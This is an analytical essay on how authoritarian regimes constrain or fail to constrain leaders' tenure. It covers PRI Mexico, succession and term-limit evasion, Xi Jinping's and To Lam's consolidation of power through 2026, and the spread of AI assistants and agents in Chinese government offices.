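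Magaloni's data on dictatorships between 1950 and 2000 fit her view that parties make power-sharing more durable. Single-party regimes had a 95 percent chance of lasting more than ten years. The chance was about 75 percent for regimes whose ruling party let opponents compete, and less than 10 percent for military regimes. These figures do not show that promotion within the party was the reason, since ruling parties also have branches, propaganda and popular support, which may also have helped them last.

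### Mexico's six-year presidents

Mexico under the PRI had one of the strictest term limits of any long-lived authoritarian regime. A president served six years and could never hold the office again. Plutarco Elías Calles founded the party that became the PRI in 1929, after a revolution that had left many armed leaders competing for power. Magaloni argues that Calles could reach a deal with them only because he ruled out his own re-election. Each could then wait for a turn instead of planning to assassinate the president.

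After leaving office, Calles dominated the next three presidents and supported Lázaro Cárdenas for the term that began in 1934. Cárdenas then replaced Calles's allies and, in 1936, sent him into exile. The ban on re-election did not itself end Calles's influence, but it required someone else to hold the presidency, and Cárdenas eventually used the office's powers against him.

The outgoing president chose the PRI's next candidate, who until 2000 always won. Mexicans called this the *dedazo*, roughly "the pointing of the finger". Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, describes how it worked:

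1. The president let three or four cabinet ministers appear to be in the running, whatever he privately intended.
2. He waited as long as possible before telling the party whom he had chosen.
3. The party rallied around the choice before the losers could organize against it.

Mexico had eleven peaceful handovers of the presidency between 1934 and 2000, one every six years. Contenders knew when the next handover would come but not who would win. Magaloni notes that maintaining this uncertainty required some deception, because the strongest contenders each had to believe they had a reasonable chance.

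The losers could also leave the party and run against the president's candidate, because the PRI let opposition parties compete. Magaloni argues that being able to threaten this strengthened the party's factions. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, Lázaro's son, left the PRI in 1987 in a dispute over how it chose its candidate. He ran for president the following year and officially came second in an election widely regarded as fraudulent.

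It is less clear that these rules limited what a president could do while in office. Zeng's study of ruling parties found that PRI presidents made policy with little input from the party. José López Portillo nationalized Mexico's banks in September 1982, with three months left in office. In 1968, under Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, security forces killed student protesters in Mexico City.

Choosing a successor gave a president some influence over the next government, but usually not for long. Carlos Salinas chose Ernesto Zedillo as the candidate to succeed him in 1994. Within three months of taking office, Zedillo's government had arrested Salinas's brother on a murder charge, and Salinas soon left the country. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of autocracies around the world by Jiang, Xi and Xie, likewise argues that aging leaders' succession arrangements restrain the next leader only temporarily.

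The Mexican rule therefore mainly limited how long a president's personal power lasted. This was still important, because no president had twenty years in which to make himself irreplaceable. Soviet officials could remove a leader at any time, but only at great risk, whereas Mexican officials could expect even an overbearing president to leave within six years. Until he left, the rule did little to protect the officials and citizens who suffered under him.

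### Naming the successor in advance

Mexico kept secret who its next president would be until late in the term. A constitution can instead specify who will take over. This could be dangerous for the leader, because an official successor gains resources and followers and may not want to wait. John Herz called this the *crown-prince problem* in 1952.

Several studies nonetheless find that succession rules protect leaders. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that dictators with such rules are less likely to face coup attempts. They argue that officials who expect to gain power by waiting have less reason to seize it early, which makes them harder for plotters to recruit. A named successor may also defend the leader, since a coup by somebody else would deprive the successor of the promised job.

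*Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021) shows that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions when they formally named the vice president as successor. A vice president's staff, money and allies discourage other factions from contesting the succession, and make the vice president much harder to push aside than a successor without a power base.

Meng's 2020 book, which covers 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010, links constitutional succession rules to peaceful handovers. Meng finds that term limits matter much less for keeping handovers peaceful because they do not settle who comes next. When a term limit forces a president out, several ministers may still fight over the job. Term limits could still affect whether a transition happens at all, since this finding concerns only whether transitions are peaceful.

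Having a ruling party does not seem to be enough to ensure a peaceful succession. Meng's earlier paper, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, used data on autocratic successions worldwide from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a party did not strongly predict a peaceful one. A party's history may matter more. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, a study of 258 rulers who were not monarchs, found that senior officials accepted a ruler's son as heir when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the successor usually came from it too.

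Sharman challenges the idea that succession rules protect insecure leaders. He used a machine-learning model to estimate coup risk in 103 countries, covering 2,400 country-years. Autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when that risk was high. Secure rulers may be more willing to appoint one. If so, countries with named successors would have fewer coups even if the successors did nothing to prevent them.

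Sharman also points out that naming one successor disappoints everybody else. When Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe made clear that he wanted his wife to succeed him, the rival camp had no other route to power, and the army removed him in 2017. Mexico's late announcements reduced this danger.

His findings contradict Meng's argument that leaders at risk of violent removal have the most reason to adopt succession rules. His paper's strengths are its global sample and direct estimate of coup risk, but a vice presidency is only one kind of succession rule. Frantz and Stein tried to separate cause from effect with a statistical method designed for cases where the supposed result may influence the cause. The evidence that succession rules prevent coups is therefore fairly good but not conclusive.

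A written succession rule can fail even when it specifies who takes over. After President Bingu wa Mutharika of Malawi died in 2012, his allies tried to install their own candidate instead of Vice President Joyce Banda, but she took office as the constitution required. *Constitutional provisions and executive succession* compares her case with successions in Nigeria and Zambia and concludes that such provisions are necessary but not sufficient for a peaceful transfer of power.

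### How often leaders evade the limits

A president's permitted time in office was due to end on 234 occasions, in 106 countries, in the data Versteeg and colleagues studied. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, about one for every four occasions, and two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. They themselves put the share higher, at about a third of presidents who reached the end of their terms, and at about half when they leave out the strongest democracies.

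| Main method | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Rule through a chosen successor | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

All sixteen amendments to abolish presidential term limits succeeded. The other amendments, which mostly sought extra terms, failed more often than they succeeded. The difference probably reflects the presidents' strength more than the method, since a president who can abolish a limit has little reason to ask for a single extra term. Courts stopped only one attempt, in Colombia, and helped in 30 percent of the successful ones.

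These figures are only a rough guide to ruling parties. Forty-six of the 60 attempts involved leaders who first came to power in democratic elections, and the study covers presidencies, not party posts. It also leaves out Xi Jinping, whose second term had not ended when the researchers collected their data.

The record in Africa is worse. By October 2023, 30 of the continent's 54 countries had no working term limit, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024). Eight of these had never had a limit or no longer had one, and in another eight, military coups had suspended or disrupted the constitution.

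African ruling parties differ greatly in whether they hold presidents to term limits. Osei and colleagues sorted cases by whether a party or an individual controlled access to office. In party-based regimes, they list nine departures at the limit and one extension, in Namibia in 1999. In personalist regimes, they list no voluntary departures, ten extensions and one failed attempt to extend.

The difference is striking, but the classification may exaggerate it, because researchers are more likely to call a regime personalist if its leader has already overridden the party. The list of voluntary departures also includes Chiluba's in Zambia, which Versteeg and colleagues count as a failed attempt to stay. Osei and colleagues describe their comparison as a weak test.

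Their account of Tanzania and Togo suggests why the pattern might be real. Tanzania's ruling party controls campaign money and the choice of candidates, and its factions are too strong for the president to dominate. Retiring presidents do not expect their successors to persecute them, and their allies can hope to keep some benefits. In Togo, jobs and protection depend on the Gnassingbé family. Its head cannot be sure that a successor would leave his relatives and supporters alone, so he has much more to lose by obeying a term limit than a Tanzanian president does.

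## How China and Vietnam built limits on leaders and undid them

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party until he died in 1976, aged 82. He had turned on many of his colleagues, including Deng Xiaoping, whom he purged twice. The leaders who survived him introduced fixed terms, retirement ages and regular meetings, and by 2013 two leaders in a row had retired. Xi Jinping has since removed or ignored most of these limits where they applied to him. Vietnam's communists relied more on dividing the top posts among different people, and To Lam, their general secretary since 2024, now holds two of those posts.

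### Deng's limits

In a speech to the Politburo on August 18, 1980, Deng blamed the disasters of Mao's rule on the system more than on Mao. He said over-concentrated power was "liable to give rise to arbitrary rule by individuals" (quoted in Shirk's *China in Xi's "New Era"*). He also complained that leaders held too many posts at once and expected to keep them for life.

The speech also served Deng's more immediate aim of weakening his main rival, Hua Guofeng. Hua, Mao's chosen successor, was party chairman, premier and head of the military commission, which commands the armed forces. He held too many posts by the standard of the speech, and Deng announced that he would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang. In June 1981 Hua lost his other two posts, and Deng took over the military commission.

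China's 1982 state constitution limited the president, the premier and the head of the legislature to two consecutive five-year terms. It set no limit for the chair of the military commission, the post from which Deng led the country. The party constitution adopted that year denied officials life tenure but did not limit how many terms the general secretary could serve, and it still does not.

| Post | Main power | Limit on terms, 1982–2018 |
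|---|---|---|
| General secretary | Leads the party | None |
| Chair of the military commission | Commands the armed forces | None |
| State president | Mostly ceremonial | Two consecutive terms |

At first China's president was an elder with limited authority. In 1993 Jiang Zemin, who already led the party and the military commission, became president too. After that, many people mistook the term limit on the presidency, the weakest of the three posts, for a limit on the leader.

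In 1982 China's Communist Party told ministers and provincial leaders to retire at 65 and their deputies at 60. For Politburo members, the age limit was only a custom, and it changed to suit the people in charge. At the 1997 congress the cut-off was 70, but Jiang Zemin stayed on at 71, while his rival Qiao Shi retired at 72. In 2002 the cut-off fell to 68, and Li Ruihuan, who had just turned 68, retired. Officials called the new custom "seven up, eight down", meaning that a leader could stay for another term at 67 but not at 68.

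A 2006 party regulation limited local leaders and the heads of central departments to two terms in the same post, but it did not cover the general secretary. These rules still mattered to lower-ranking officials, because regular retirements gave them a reasonable idea of when posts would open.

### Two leaders retire

Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002, the presidency in 2003 and the military commission in 2004. According to Shirk, no ruler of a communist country had left office before except through death or a coup. That is slightly overstated, since Nguyen Van Linh had retired as Vietnam's general secretary in 1991, but a departure like Jiang's was new for China. Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, left the party and military posts in November 2012 and the presidency four months later.

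The handover of 2002 was incomplete, because Jiang kept command of the army for almost two years after Hu took over the party. Deng, who had died before the handover, had also chosen Hu as a future leader ten years earlier, when Hu joined the Politburo Standing Committee at 49. Hu's rise may therefore owe more to Deng's wishes than to any rule.

The 2012 handover is better evidence, because Deng had been dead for fifteen years and Hu left all his posts within months. Senior officials also seem to have had a say in choosing Xi. In 2007 the party polled several hundred of them on candidates for the Politburo, and Xi reportedly did very well.

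The party kept to its timetable for that handover, but its leaders fought over who would benefit from it. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Xi's main rival, Bo Xilai, later went to prison, as did Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen internal security. Both men had used the police for political ends.

### The vote of 2018 and the third term

At the party congress of October 2017, Xi promoted nobody who looked like a successor. In January 2018 the Central Committee approved changes to the state constitution at a closed meeting. The public learned on February 25 that one of the changes would abolish the president's term limit. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the changes on March 11 by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions.

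Officials said the leader's three posts should follow the same rules. They argued that since the party and military posts had no term limit, the presidency should have none either. It was true that those two posts had no limit, but the party could also have made the rules match by limiting all three.

Xi did not need the amendment to stay in power. He could have kept control of the party and the army and let somebody else be president, as Deng had done. The amendment's main effect was that officials learned, more than four years in advance, that the top job would probably not become vacant in 2022. They had plenty of time to object together, but outsiders saw no sign that they did.

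In October 2022 the new Central Committee gave Xi a third term as general secretary. He was 69, a year past the customary retirement age. Zhang Youxia, the army's senior general, stayed on the Politburo at 72. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, another Standing Committee member, left at 67, although the custom would have allowed both to stay. The custom no longer forced Xi's allies to retire or assured other leaders that they could stay until the usual age.

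### The offices Xi used

Xi centralized power while building up the party's organization. As Tsai explains in the conclusion to *Reshaping the State*, Mao attacked the bureaucracy with mass movements, whereas Xi has worked through a stronger one.

*Leading groups* are small party committees that coordinate the work of several ministries. Suppose the environment ministry wants to close a steel mill and the industry ministry wants to keep it open. If a leading group chaired by Xi settles the dispute instead of the premier's cabinet, Xi gains the influence over both ministries that the premier would have had.

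The *General Office* handles the leadership's documents and daily business. Tsai finds that leaders since Mao have used it to strengthen their authority, and that aides such as Ding Xuexiang, who ran the office in Xi's second term, gained power under Xi. According to Ajirotutu and colleagues, senior leaders must record and report their meetings, so any who meet informally risk being suspected of forming a faction. This makes it much more dangerous for officials to find out whether their colleagues would also act against the top leader.

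The party's discipline commission investigates members for corruption and disloyalty. Under Xi it absorbed the state's supervisory bodies, gaining authority over officials throughout the government. The Organization Department screens candidates for promotion. A fast track favors selected graduates, technical experts and people with close ties to Xi.

Hu's followers rose through the Communist Youth League, but Tsai finds that the League now deals only with youth work and is no longer a fast route to high office. A future rival would find it harder to build a following there.

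Tsai calls this process institution building, and in the ordinary sense it is. But in Meng's sense the party has become less institutionalized, because Xi can take back any power these offices give. Tsai's case studies explain how orders reach local offices better than they explain bargaining inside the Politburo, which outsiders know very little about.

### The plenum of October 2026

A full meeting of the Central Committee is called a plenum. The committee elected in 2022 held its fifth plenum from October 26 to 29, 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The table compares this attendance with that of earlier meetings, using totals from The Tribune's *Party leaders fall from grace at fourth plenum*.

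| Meeting | Full members and alternates present | Share of the 376 elected in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 373 | 99% |
| 2024 | 364 | 97% |
| October 2025 | 315 | 84% |
| October 2026 | 279 | 74% |

The 2025 turnout was already the lowest since Mao's death, according to Brookings' *Assessing China's fourth plenum*.

In October 2026, 43 of the 205 full seats were empty. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarizes an analysis in The Diplomat, reports that 24 seats had no current member and nearly 20 members did not attend, only three of whom were formally under investigation. The party had removed 37 full members and 15 alternates since 2022. Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, quotes the Singapore-based researcher Chen Gang, who calls losses on this scale unprecedented since China's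 reforms began.

The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). They included Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui, both members of the Politburo chosen in 2022. A third member, General He Weidong, had fallen from power earlier.

Zhang Shengmin, a general who had run the military's discipline inspections, was the only person promoted to the Politburo. La República's *China eleva a un actor clave en las purgas de Xi* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Spanish, notes that nobody had joined the Politburo between congresses for more than 30 years. Loo counts Xi and Zhang Shengmin as the only active members of the seven-seat military commission, although IANS gives a slightly higher number.

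Officers have suffered most. *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, counts 27 military members among the 37 absent from the October 2025 plenum. OSW, a Polish research institute, counts 22 of the committee's 33 generals as absent.

The party attributes the expulsions to corruption. The day after the plenum, a discipline commission official said the leadership had eliminated "serious hidden dangers" in the party, the state and the military. Many of those expelled may well have taken bribes. Their guilt would not make the purge less useful to Xi, because where bribery is common, whoever decides which cases to investigate can remove almost anybody.

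### A selectorate the leader can empty

Formally, the Central Committee controls its own membership, because the party constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the committee to expel a member. But the constitution also lets the Politburo expel members when the committee is not in session and seek confirmation later. By the time the plenum voted in October, the members in question had already lost their posts and could not rally support there. The Soviet Central Committee was in much the same position in July 1953, when it met to condemn Beria while he was already being held in a bunker.

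Chen takes the number of confirmed expulsions as proof that the whole party endorses Xi. The vote is weak evidence of that, because members who might have objected had good reason to keep quiet.

Filling the empty seats also involves discretion. Alternates are supposed to move up into vacant seats, but the plenum filled only ten of the 24, with 117 alternates present. The Diplomat's analysis attributes this to Xi's growing caution about whom he promotes.

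Reciprocal accountability, as Roeder and Shirk describe it, should make this dangerous for Xi. Officials who see the leader removing many of their colleagues have a reason to act against him before he removes them too, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. But Xi has removed almost a fifth of the full members, and no attempt against him has become public.

One possible reason is that Khrushchev threatened whole groups at once, by splitting regional committees and imposing quotas, whereas Xi's investigators charge people one by one. Civilians may also think the purge is mainly about the army, and every removal opens a post for somebody else. Above all, the plotters of 1964 had the head of the KGB on their side, and Xi keeps replacing the people who could play that role. In July 2025 Ajirotutu and colleagues still described Xi as heavily reliant on Zhang Youxia, who was out of the party fifteen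 months later.

The same events could mean that Xi is less secure than he looks. The people he has removed won their seats at the 2022 congress, after ten years of his anti-corruption campaign, so he had approved them and later found he could not trust them. Ajirotutu and colleagues saw no sign that Xi had lost authority in 2025, but they could no longer rule out a realignment among senior officials. They expect him to become less able to dictate terms as he ages and the succession remains open.

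Even if the committee's members can no longer remove Xi, they can still carry out his orders badly. In January 2026 Xi attacked "two-faced" officials who praise the center's instructions and then ignore them. The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026) reports that he also complained of "performative obedience". Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that local officials often pretend to comply or stay passive. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich explained that punishment does not help much, because officials who risk it both for mistakes and for doing nothing will document everything and report the numbers their superiors want.

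Officials can limit a ruler by slowing policies down, but unlike the threat of removal, this doesn't push the ruler to consult anyone or leave on time. They also have this power only as long as they handle the work.

The selection of the next Central Committee has already begun. On November 7, 2026, the party announced that 2,360 delegates would be elected to the congress due in the second half of 2027. According to *"내 후계자는 없다" 시진핑, 20년 장기집권 길 열리나* (이상목, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, 38 electoral units will choose the delegates by the end of June 2027. The units must reject anyone they consider politically unfit, however good the person's other assessments. Observers widely expect the Central Committee elected by these delegates to choose Xi, who is 73, for a term that would run until 2032.

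The people who could vote against him in 2027 will therefore owe their seats to delegates who passed a loyalty test. The present committee could in theory act before then, but its members would have to agree in secret, with most of the army's representatives gone and the discipline commission watching.

### Whether the rules ever bound a leader

Scholars disagree about whether Xi broke a working system or revealed that there had never been one. The best-known argument that the system worked is Andrew Nathan's *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003). Nathan argued that norms had come to govern succession in China and that merit counted for more in promotions, and that both changes helped explain why the regime had survived the crisis of 1989.

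| Scholar | Claim | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Nathan | Norms on succession had taken hold by 2002 | Leaders leave on schedule, and one who tries to stay meets resistance |
| Susan Shirk | The rules were real but reversible | Collective leadership and personal rule alternate |
| Joseph Fewsmith | Leninist parties tend toward personal rule | Leaders obey the rules only while they are too weak to break them |
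| Victor Shih | Leaders fill high posts with people too weak to threaten them | Limits disappear once nobody near the top has an independent following |
| Joseph Torigian | Prestige, damaging information and force decide contests | Formal votes confirm a result reached elsewhere |

The start of the reform period supports the doubters. In 1978 Hua Guofeng led the party, the government and the military commission, and Deng was formally his subordinate in all three. Torigian argues that the two differed less over policy than historians used to think, and that Hua was willing to consult his colleagues. Although Deng warned against one-man rule, he won because he had far more standing among the revolution's veterans and in the army, not through formal rules.

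The rules did not protect the next two party leaders either. Hu Yaobang lost the post of general secretary in 1987 after Deng and other elders turned against him. The Central Committee then secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to Deng, who had left the Standing Committee. Zhao Ziyang lost the post of general secretary in 1989 and spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

Ajirotutu and colleagues write that the party has never permanently brought down a supreme leader since 1949. This holds only if Hua, Hu Yaobang and Zhao do not count as supreme leaders. The doubters would say something close to that, since the three men's titles did not give them supreme power.

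Hu Jintao's retirement in 2012 fits almost every view. Nathan would say that Hu followed a norm. Fewsmith, who sets out his case in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), would say that Hu never controlled enough key posts to stay in office. Zeng's finding that Hu could not place more followers in the richest provinces is consistent with both explanations.

Jiang's retirement in 2002 is more informative because Jiang was stronger. He had led the party for thirteen years and had many allies on the new Standing Committee. He still gave up the party leadership, though he kept command of the army for almost two more years. One retirement cannot support a whole theory, but this one is hard to explain if rules and expectations had no force.

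Events since 2018 count heavily against Nathan's view as he first stated it, because it implied that Xi's decision to stay would meet organized resistance. Shirk's account fits better because it allows that the rules were both real and fragile. But a theory that personal and collective rule alternate is hard to test unless it also predicts when the next shift will come. The theory would gain support if officials restored term limits after Xi, as they introduced them after Mao.

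Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) offers a reason for the timing. In old age, Mao preferred to promote people with compromised records or little experience because they could not threaten him. Veterans such as Deng and Chen Yun outlived Mao and could restrain one another in the 1980s, but they were all gone by 2012. None of the politicians who followed had fought beside the generals or could count on their personal loyalty. This fits the lack of resistance to Xi. It is less clear why Hu did not take the same opportunity, unless he was one of the weak leaders.

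The rules did have some effect. Xi had the presidential limit repealed years before it would have applied to him, which would have been pointless if nobody cared about it. The rules also seem to have made it harder for Jiang to stay on, and they governed the careers of thousands of officials below him. But they could not stop a leader who controlled appointments, discipline and the army.

### Vietnam's divided posts

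Vietnam's Communist Party has much the same structure as China's, but since the economic reforms of 1986 it has usually given its four top posts to four people. The general secretary was first among equals in this group of "four pillars", which also includes the state president, the prime minister and the chair of the National Assembly. Nguyen Khac Giang, in Fulcrum's *Vietnam's Reconfigured Leadership* (2026), calls this division an important check on concentrating power in any one office.

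Vietnam's Central Committee has also overruled its leaders. In 2001 it refused to give General Secretary Le Kha Phieu another term, although most of the Politburo had backed him. In 2012 the Politburo asked the committee to discipline a Politburo member, generally understood to be Prime Minister Nguyen Tan Dung, and the committee declined. China's Central Committee has done nothing comparable in public since Mao's death.

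Unlike China, Vietnam set a term limit for the party leader. The party statutes adopted in 2011 allow a general secretary no more than two consecutive terms. But in 2021 the party gave Nguyen Phu Trong a third term, at age 76. Trong had also been state president since 2018, when the previous president died in office. According to DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026), the party has also become more willing to exempt aging leaders from its retirement rules.

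Trong's anti-corruption campaign did more lasting damage to the division of power. To Lam ran the investigations as minister of public security from 2016 to 2024. Between January 2023 and April 2024, two state presidents and the chair of the National Assembly resigned. Officials in separate posts could restrain the general secretary only if they were reasonably safe, and the ministry could investigate all of them.

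### To Lam takes a second post

To Lam became state president in May 2024 and general secretary that August, after Trong died. He held both posts for about two months. DW reports that he then came under pressure to give up the presidency, which went to Luong Cuong, an army general.

In September 2025 the party's Regulation 368 added a fifth pillar, the standing member of the Secretariat, who is in effect the general secretary's deputy. The new pillar was a party post close to To Lam's own, so it divided power less than it appeared to. The congress of January 2026 gave To Lam a full term as general secretary, and on April 7 the National Assembly unanimously elected him state president as well, so four people now hold the five pillar posts.

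Giang calls the merger unprecedented since the country's reunification. Trong and To Lam had each held both posts before, so the new element is the party's plan to combine them for a full five-year term. In 2024 To Lam's colleagues could still make him give up the presidency, but eighteen months later they either could not keep the posts separate or no longer wanted to.

### How much collective leadership is left

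In Fulcrum's *To Lam's Consolidation of Power* (2026), Le Hong Hiep describes To Lam as a strongman and his consolidation of power as a significant break with collective leadership. Hiep attributes To Lam's power mainly to the security ministry, whose investigators give him leverage over other politicians. His allies run the ministry, the party's personnel commission and Ho Chi Minh City. Politicians from his home province, Hung Yen, hold 10 percent of Central Committee seats, although the province has only 3.5 percent of the population.

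Giang counts 20 committee members from Hung Yen, To Lam's home province, but 24 from Ninh Binh. Military and police officers together hold about 26 percent of the full seats, well below their peak of 41.9 percent in 1986. These numbers do not show a takeover of the committee. To Lam's position depends more on which posts his allies hold than on how many posts they hold.

Lam Duc Vu, writing in Asia Times, thinks talk of dismantling collective leadership may be overstated. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Luong Cuong did little to shape policy while he held it. The Politburo still decides by vote, and the party's internal discipline still works. To Lam mainly gains the right to sign treaties and make state visits himself. But Vu worries that each merger of posts weakens the custom of sharing power and makes the next merger easier.

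Vu is probably right that the presidency adds little to To Lam's power. But when someone else held the office, it gave a possible rival a high rank and a public role, and To Lam's colleagues have lost that. The argument about voting in the Politburo is weaker, because Vu also accepts that To Lam commands that body.

Giang takes a position between the two and calls the result a "thinner collective leadership". Mergers cut the number of provinces by 46 percent, but provincial and local officials lost only about 10 percent of their seats on the Central Committee. They still hold around 30 percent of the committee's seats, a bloc that could in principle resist the leader as Soviet regional secretaries did. But officials from Hung Yen and the security ministry now run a disproportionate number of provinces, and secretaries who owe their jobs to the same patron are less likely to act against him.

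Vietnam still has not moved as far toward one-man rule as Xi's China. Hunter Marston, a researcher quoted by DW, points out that To Lam has not purged senior generals on anything like the scale Xi has. The defense minister has gained a second post as deputy prime minister, so the army is represented in the cabinet. Giang thinks officials could revive the formal limits under the right conditions, just as they had moved from dominant individual leaders to more collegial rule by the 1990s. Hiep fears that a sudden illness or retirement would set off a power struggle, because the system now depends so heavily on one person.

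### Rewriting the party statutes

To Lam also leads the review of the statutes that limit his terms. On July 30, 2026, Tuoi Tre's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước làm Trưởng Ban Chỉ đạo* (2026) reported that the Politburo had set up a steering committee for the review, with him as its head. The committee first met on August 5. According to Viet Nam News' *Party Statutes must be practical, future-ready* (2026), he told the members that the statutes remained basically valid but had to reflect the new structure of government and improve control over the use of power.

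The Central Committee took up the review at a plenum that opened on October 5. Xinhua's *Vietnam's 14th party central committee to review research outline* (2026) reports that the committee was to comment on a research outline. To Lam asked for changes only where they were necessary and would last. The review is part of preparations for the next congress, due in 2031, so it is too early to know what will change.

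One of To Lam's principles is that the statutes should contain only fundamental, long-term matters and leave details to lower regulations. This is a sensible way to draft a constitution, but any limit that moves from the statutes to a regulation will be easier for a leader to change. Only a party congress can amend the statutes, whereas the leadership can issue regulations between congresses, as it did when it added the fifth pillar.

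In 2031, To Lam will be 73 and will have served one full term and the last seventeen months of Trong's. If the party counts the partial term, the two-term limit in the present statutes would require him to leave. But he might be able to stay without amending them, since the party made an exception for Trong in 2021 without removing the limit.

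## What AI now does in government and party offices

Officials can slow or weaken a leader's orders because the leader depends on them for five kinds of work. AI now does part of each, though far more of some than of others. The table describes China in late 2026.

| Officials' work | Example | What AI mostly does |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out decisions | Check an application for a permit | Reads the documents and drafts an opinion for an official to approve |
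| Report from below | Tell the city which complaints are increasing | Sorts complaints, drafts reports and analyzes camera footage |
| Mobilize the public | Get neighbors to follow a new rule | Answers questions, sends reminders and censors posts |
| Fill posts | Choose a county's next party secretary | Combines some of the information that party committees can use |
| Watch other officials | Find out who took a bribe | Flags suspicious records for investigators to check |

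### Shenzhen's AI employees

On February 18, 2025, Futian, a central district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees", programs built on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Shenzhen Government Online, they covered 240 kinds of task, including processing documents and attracting investment. Another district, Longgang, had already connected the model to systems that support more than 20,000 civil servants. Gao Zeng, deputy head of Futian's digital services bureau, told China Daily that the tools would only assist civil servants, not replace them.

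In March 2026 Futian began using agents. The new version is based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (Chen Hong, 2026) describes how it handles changes to health permits. Staff used to check each application by hand before the formal review, which could take a full working day. The agent downloads and checks seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes. This is close to the restaurant permit in an AI-run office, except that an official still decides.

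By June the district had 43 types of AI employee. Song, Lin and Dang (2026), in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线*, report large savings of time:

| Task | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Create a work order | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Draft the minutes of a meeting | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Draft a proposal for handling a document | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Process data on similar complaints | About 2 weeks | 1 day |

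A human "guardian" reviews the complaint reports. The figures come from a district promoting its own program and measure speed, not whether the decisions were right.

Shenzhen's complaint service receives about 60,000 calls a day, which staff have to sort into more than 4,000 categories. Ma Jiangbo's column *大变局！铁饭碗迎来新挑战* (2026) says that AI suggests where to send each case with 95 percent accuracy, and that a human dispatcher must approve the suggestion. At that rate, about 3,000 suggestions a day would be wrong. New dispatchers using the system handle 1.73 times as many cases as before.

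The dispatcher's approval is useful only if the dispatcher checks the AI's suggestions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments from the United States to China use for purposes such as surveillance and policing, and finds that human oversight can become meaningless when users do not follow the rules for it. The stakes are much lower at a complaint hotline, but its staff also have a reason to accept suggestions quickly.

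Shenzhen is unusually advanced, but many other places use similar tools. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had already deployed. In August 2026 Guangdong province launched an AI toolbox for public employees, according to the People's Daily article *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (2026). But official lists can overstate how much is running. For example, the Shenzhen government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单* includes a planned advice service for about 500,000 people involved in labor disputes.

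### What the central government allows

In October 2025 two central agencies issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). They list 13 uses for AI in government, such as drafting documents, assigning tasks, helping law enforcement officers and predicting disasters. They also require government departments to keep AI in a "supportive" role.

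The guidelines tell departments to take reasonable measures against false output, such as manual review, automatic controls, or comparing the answers of several models. They do not require a person to check every answer. They also encourage departments to explore the use of agents.

Counties and lower levels should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own, partly to avoid waste and security risks. A county secretary may therefore come to depend on software that the province or city runs, which bears on whose orders the software follows.

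In 2026 three central departments issued further guidance specifically on AI agents, listing 19 typical uses. Xinhua reported in November on an example from Wuhan's Qiaokou district, where a neighborhood worker enters a resident's request and an agent writes a reply based on local policy, classifies the request, creates a work order and sends it to the right office. The worker still talks to the resident, but the agent does most of the office work that follows.

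In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. One agent coordinates others that handle matters such as traffic and public security. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities chosen for the system, and that people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Chinese police describe their machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and when Weber wrote, police robots could identify suspicious behavior but not arrest anyone.

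As of late 2026, AI agents can plan multi-step tasks, read and write documents, use other software and correct some of their own mistakes. The strongest ones often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can easily check a permit application and write the decision.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, told Xinhua that agents are still not stable enough over long tasks for organizations' core work. Xinhua also lists leaks of private data, actions beyond an agent's authority and loss of control among the risks that limit their use. An office that issues thousands of permits needs someone to be accountable for those issued wrongly, and at present that person is an official.

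### How many posts have gone

There is much less evidence that AI is replacing officials than that it is helping them. Some of the clearest figures come from Hong Kong, whose civil service is separate from the mainland's. Ma reports that the city expected to cut nearly 5,000 posts in the 2026–27 financial year, from a civil service of about 188,000. Junior posts made up 57 percent of the cuts but only about 40 percent of the service, while senior posts made up 3 percent of the cuts.

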